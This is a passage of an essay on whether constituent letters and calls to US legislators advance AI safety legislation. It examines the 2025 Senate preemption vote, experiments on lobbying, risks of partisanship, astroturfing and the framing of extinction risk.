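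More importantly, ControlAI's messages don't fit the example. They were sent over about a year, and its standard letter names no bill, so most of them had no scheduled vote to influence. They may have had other effects, such as making a member more willing to meet ControlAI's staff or to take AI risk seriously when a bill does arrive. Dickens's model doesn't cover these effects, and it would be a mistake to add up general appeals and count the total as a tenth of a law.

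### The 99–1 vote against preemption

The case AI campaigners most like to cite is a US Senate vote from 2025. In May, the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Groups including PauseAI US had urged people to call their senators, and campaigners often credit the result to public outcry.

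The victory was less decisive than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, had agreed on a weaker, five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and moved to strike the entire ban. By the time of the vote the ban had clearly lost, and Cruz voted against it too, so not all 99 senators who voted to remove it had been persuaded to oppose it. Removing the ban took 51 votes, and if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it, the outcome depended on four Republicans.

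Those Republicans were under pressure from many groups. The 260 state lawmakers whose letter Encode applauded came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, and a Republican senator would find the governors hard to dismiss. Child-safety groups opposed the ban, as did musicians, who worried about AI copies of their voices. The musicians' concern mattered especially to Blackburn, whose state has a law against such copies. Josh Hawley of Missouri had opposed the ban for his own reasons.

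PauseAI US also reports 500 calls from the public against preemption. If all of them went to the Senate before the vote, that would average five per senator, though other groups were organising calls too and some offices may have received far more. A senator who was already uneasy could have found the calls reassuring, and they may have helped keep attention on the subject during a crowded budget debate. But the ban might have failed without any calls.

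The vote can't show whether messages changed votes, because there was no group of similar senators who received none. Calls were part of a broad and successful opposition, but that doesn't establish that they caused the defeat, and the 99–1 margin doesn't measure their effect. The case is also a poor guide to the prospects of the AI Kill Switch Act, because campaigners in 2025 only had to get a provision removed from a bill, while in 2026 they need Congress to pass a bill.

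Campaign groups could produce much better evidence themselves. ControlAI's tools already match each user to particular legislators, so before the next vote the group could pick half of the undecided members at random, direct its supporters to those first, and compare how the two halves vote. Bergan has urged citizen groups to run such experiments. The group would have to leave some persuadable members alone for a few weeks, which is a lot to ask of people who believe AI could cause human extinction.

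## Objections from expert policy work, polarisation and backlash

A campaign that wins a few votes can still be a mistake, because the money might have done more good paying for experts, and a clumsy campaign could turn one party against AI safety or make everyone who raises the subject look like a crank. Anton Leicht's September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* gives one of the fullest versions of this case, and later events have tested parts of it.

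### Experts or crowds

Leicht wants AI safety groups to rely on "good research, deep engagement and eminently reasonable negotiation". Nobody yet knows which AI laws would work best, and the answer changes as the technology does. Experts can drop an outdated proposal, but supporters who have rallied around one demand may treat a change of plan as betrayal. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, its demand would be unworkable today. Extinction risk also has no figure that shows whether a policy is working. Leicht contrasts this with road safety, where campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying.

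The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill now in Congress on oversight of the most advanced AI, shows how much can depend on drafting. As introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, it would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep any state law more protective than the federal one. If an office logs a call only as "supports AI safety", it won't know which version the caller wants.

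Experts can also suggest wording for bills. Jason Green-Lowe, as director of the Center for AI Policy, reported in 2025 that three congressional offices had accepted his group's edits to their bills, though none of those bills passed. This was direct lobbying, which is done by paid advocates or experts rather than constituents. The group held 406 congressional meetings in under two years and tried to see most of the staffers responsible for AI about once a quarter. Many of these staffers had never heard that AI could pose a catastrophic risk.

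If safety groups don't supply Congress with expertise, companies will. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and six of the largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026).

But there is little evidence that expert information changes legislators' positions. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, describe four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. They randomly chose which legislators would get a lobbyist's information about bills on veterans or higher education, then checked how often legislators supported the bills in public:

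| Contact | Sign of support | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One face-to-face briefing | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Emailed research sheet | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Emailed and posted research sheet | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Email from a trade association's president | Tweet | 0% | 0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and none favours the lobbyist. The face-to-face experiment is the most informative. The lobbyist, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. Allowing for chance, his briefings could have raised support by about three percentage points at most. He was closer to a committed volunteer than to a professional, so the result also suggests that PauseAI members may gain little support by meeting legislators they can't vote for.

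The email experiments are weaker tests. In two of them, every legislator received a request to tweet and some also received a page of research, so the experiments measured the effect of the research, not of the request. In the last one, nobody tweeted.

A legislative staffer gave the same veterans' briefing to other members, who then cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staffers more than lobbyists. However, two already popular bills came up unusually often in the staffer's share. Adjusting for the mix of bills cut the staffer's advantage from ten points to four, with a margin of error of about six, so the remaining advantage could be due to chance. An earlier experiment with the same staffer found an effect of about five points.

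Camp and colleagues also summarise two experiments by other researchers. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbyists could shift a legislator's position by taking a staffer to dinner, but not by lobbying the staffer at the capitol, so the relationship may matter more than the information.

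Camp and colleagues tested lobbying on bills that were largely final. They suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while a bill is being drafted or a committee is deciding whether to take it up. Green-Lowe's group did much of its work at that stage, so the study's results don't count against the group's work. On the available evidence, experts are the better choice for shaping a bill, while constituents are better for winning votes on it.

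Expert policy work and contact from constituents also compete less than the objection implies, because a nurse who phones Congress for ten minutes would not otherwise have spent that time redrafting a bill. They do compete for donors' money, and Green-Lowe argued for spending more of it on advocacy and less on research. He was raising funds at the time for his group, which was 30 days from closure, and most of the advocacy he described was direct lobbying. But he also brought student groups to Washington, because in his experience offices were more attentive after hearing from their own constituents.

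ControlAI combines the methods on a larger scale. Since mid-2025, it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staffers while its supporters have sent messages. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a guide for volunteers, draws on more than 140 ControlAI briefings and reports that one in three lawmakers took a public stance after hearing the case. The rate is high, but lawmakers who agree to a briefing may already be partly persuaded.

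Leicht objects to a broad movement organised around AI safety, but not to all public pressure. Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular set of people, and praises Encode for pairing youth advocacy with bills against child sexual abuse material.

### A party issue

Another fear is that mass campaigns will make AI risk a partisan issue. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that if AI safety becomes "a left v right issue we're in a lot of trouble", and adds that this is almost inevitably happening. A party that sees AI risk as its opponents' cause can block bills regardless of their merits.

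Events in autumn 2026 offer some evidence. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic and given up his shares in the company, posted that its developers believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

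Some Republicans were scornful. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from competitors, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House passed AI safeguards. Johnson instead cancelled the last day of votes, and members left until after the November election without passing any broad safeguards.

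The parties were divided, but not completely. Ten representatives, three of them Republicans, signed a letter urging House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley was already investigating OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. In *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, Touchberry (2026) found that Democrats generally favoured strict rules more than Republicans did, but that both parties were divided internally. Some of the gap was also ordinary election-season politics, since an opposition party has good reason to demand action that the majority's leaders are refusing. By early November Trump had softened too, telling Reuters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China.

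Voters are less divided than their representatives. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. People who agree about the pace may still disagree about a law, but Republican members have plenty of worried constituents.

The two bills began differently. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar, a Democrat, are both leading progressives, so Republicans had an easy reason to dismiss the superintelligence ban as a left-wing project. The AI Kill Switch Act has had a lead sponsor from each party since the start. PRIA's list of its cosponsors shows what happened next:

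| Date in 2026 | New cosponsors | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 1 Republican | Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the bill two days after OpenAI discloses the breach |
| 24 July to 14 September | None | Coxon's warning, 8 September |
| 15 September | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | House about to leave for recess |
| 1 to 19 October | 9 Democrats | Election campaign |

The bill is still bipartisan, but less so than it was. Asking for a moderate bill with a Republican sponsor evidently doesn't guarantee that support will grow evenly in both parties.

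It's hard to blame letter-writers for this. The 5 Calls script was online by 9 September, and by the next day a ready-made letter on Resistbot had 776 signers, fewer than two per House district. No new cosponsor joined in the seven weeks after the bill's introduction, and the first two joined a week after Coxon's post. The ten representatives who wrote to House leaders also based their appeal on incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This suggests events did more than letters to move Congress, although the August break explains some of the delay in gaining cosponsors and the news may have prompted more people to call.

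If campaigns did little to attract the attention, they deserve little blame for the partisan reaction to it. Cruz and the other Republican senators were objecting to AI companies and their employees. A constituent with no stake in the industry is harder to accuse of trying to shut out competitors.

Polarisation could still grow if most callers are Democrats, because Republican offices will hear little about AI and may conclude that only Democrats care about it. ControlAI calls itself strictly non-partisan, but its message total doesn't show how many messages went to each party's members. To limit this risk, a campaign should probably recruit in Republican districts first, even if volunteers are easier to find elsewhere.

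### Extreme claims and bad laws

Not every Democrat welcomed Coxon's warning. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender anonymously that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker was objecting to the extreme prediction, but still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it. The comment was about Coxon, and voters who write to Congress may get more patience.

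ControlAI's experience suggests otherwise. According to *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, early critics were wrong to predict that "nobody will sign with the word extinction". But the guide also tells volunteers to start with the scientists who are worried rather than with doom, spend longer on solutions than on the problem, and have a specific request ready. This advice is compatible with the anonymous Democrat's complaint if legislators are put off by frightening predictions that come with nothing they can do about them.

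Persuading legislators and recruiting the public may call for different messages. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another forum post, says a three-person ControlAI team won over more than 100 parliamentarians with the extinction argument, but considers that argument wrong for building public pressure. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of over 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while campaigners were talking more about existential risk. People may simply have got used to AI, so the fall doesn't show that the warnings backfired. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also argues that talking directly about existential risk won't build the public movement that AI policy needs.

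More familiar worries are easier to organise around. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favourably than ICE, the federal immigration-enforcement agency, and argues that fears about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance overlap with fears about losing control of AI. Leicht warns that people who join because they are angry about jobs or technology companies may steer the movement towards those subjects, and that politicians can then satisfy them with laws that do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

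Constituent contact can avoid some of this, because constituents' reasons for writing can differ from what they request. A translator can write about losing work to AI and still ask the member to cosponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. This works only if the campaign supplies a specific request.

Some people who have studied constituent contact suspect that form emails might do more harm than good, presumably by annoying staffers and making real concern look manufactured. Nobody has shown this, and many staffers say form emails have at least some influence. The more likely harm is that supporters who would have written a personal letter send a template instead.

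Leicht's most serious objection concerns astroturfing, in which an organisation manufactures support and passes it off as spontaneous. Legislators care about 5,000 angry callers mainly as a sign that many more voters agree. If opponents can show that a well-funded group recruited those callers, the sign loses its value, and legislators may start to dismiss people who would have called anyway. Leicht believes the 2025 fight over preemption went well partly because the opposition looked genuine, and that PauseAI escaped accusations of astroturfing only because its part was so small.

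ControlAI's 195,000 messages make it easier to accuse campaigns of astroturfing. Staffers in the letter experiment rated members of citizens' groups as the least representative writers. Still, organising real constituents is different from inventing them, and nearly every cause that lobbies Congress organises its supporters. Campaigns can limit the damage by disclosing their funders and encouraging people to write in their own words.

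Other critics object to what the campaigns ask for. In 2023 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would backfire, because safety researchers would lose the chance to learn from more capable models and development would move to countries with looser rules. Developers didn't pause, and today's models are far more capable than those of 2023, so her argument about what researchers would have missed then no longer applies. Her concern about other countries still applies to any ban that only the United States adopts, which is one reason ControlAI wants a worldwide ban.

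These objections are not reasons to avoid contacting a legislator. Someone who agrees with Belrose can call Congress to oppose the Sanders–Casar bill and, in the same call, support the AI Kill Switch Act, which wouldn't impose a pause. An effective campaign can still promote a bad law, so people should read the bill before using the campaign's script.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has long argued the opposite of Leicht. She says that experts working quietly inside the system need outside pressure, and that a public demand for a pause makes their more modest proposals easier to accept. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* is more combative, saying there is "no more time or use for appeasement". It also argues that the lack of a mass movement so far doesn't show that the public is indifferent, because ChatGPT is less than four years old and most people have barely had time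 to adjust.

Leicht accepts part of Elmore's argument. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones, as long as people see the two as clearly separate. Leicht doubts that legislators will make that distinction on AI, where protesters and policy experts often share the same funders and the same "AI safety" label. Elmore's strategy depends on legislators telling the two groups apart, and nobody has yet asked staffers whether they do.
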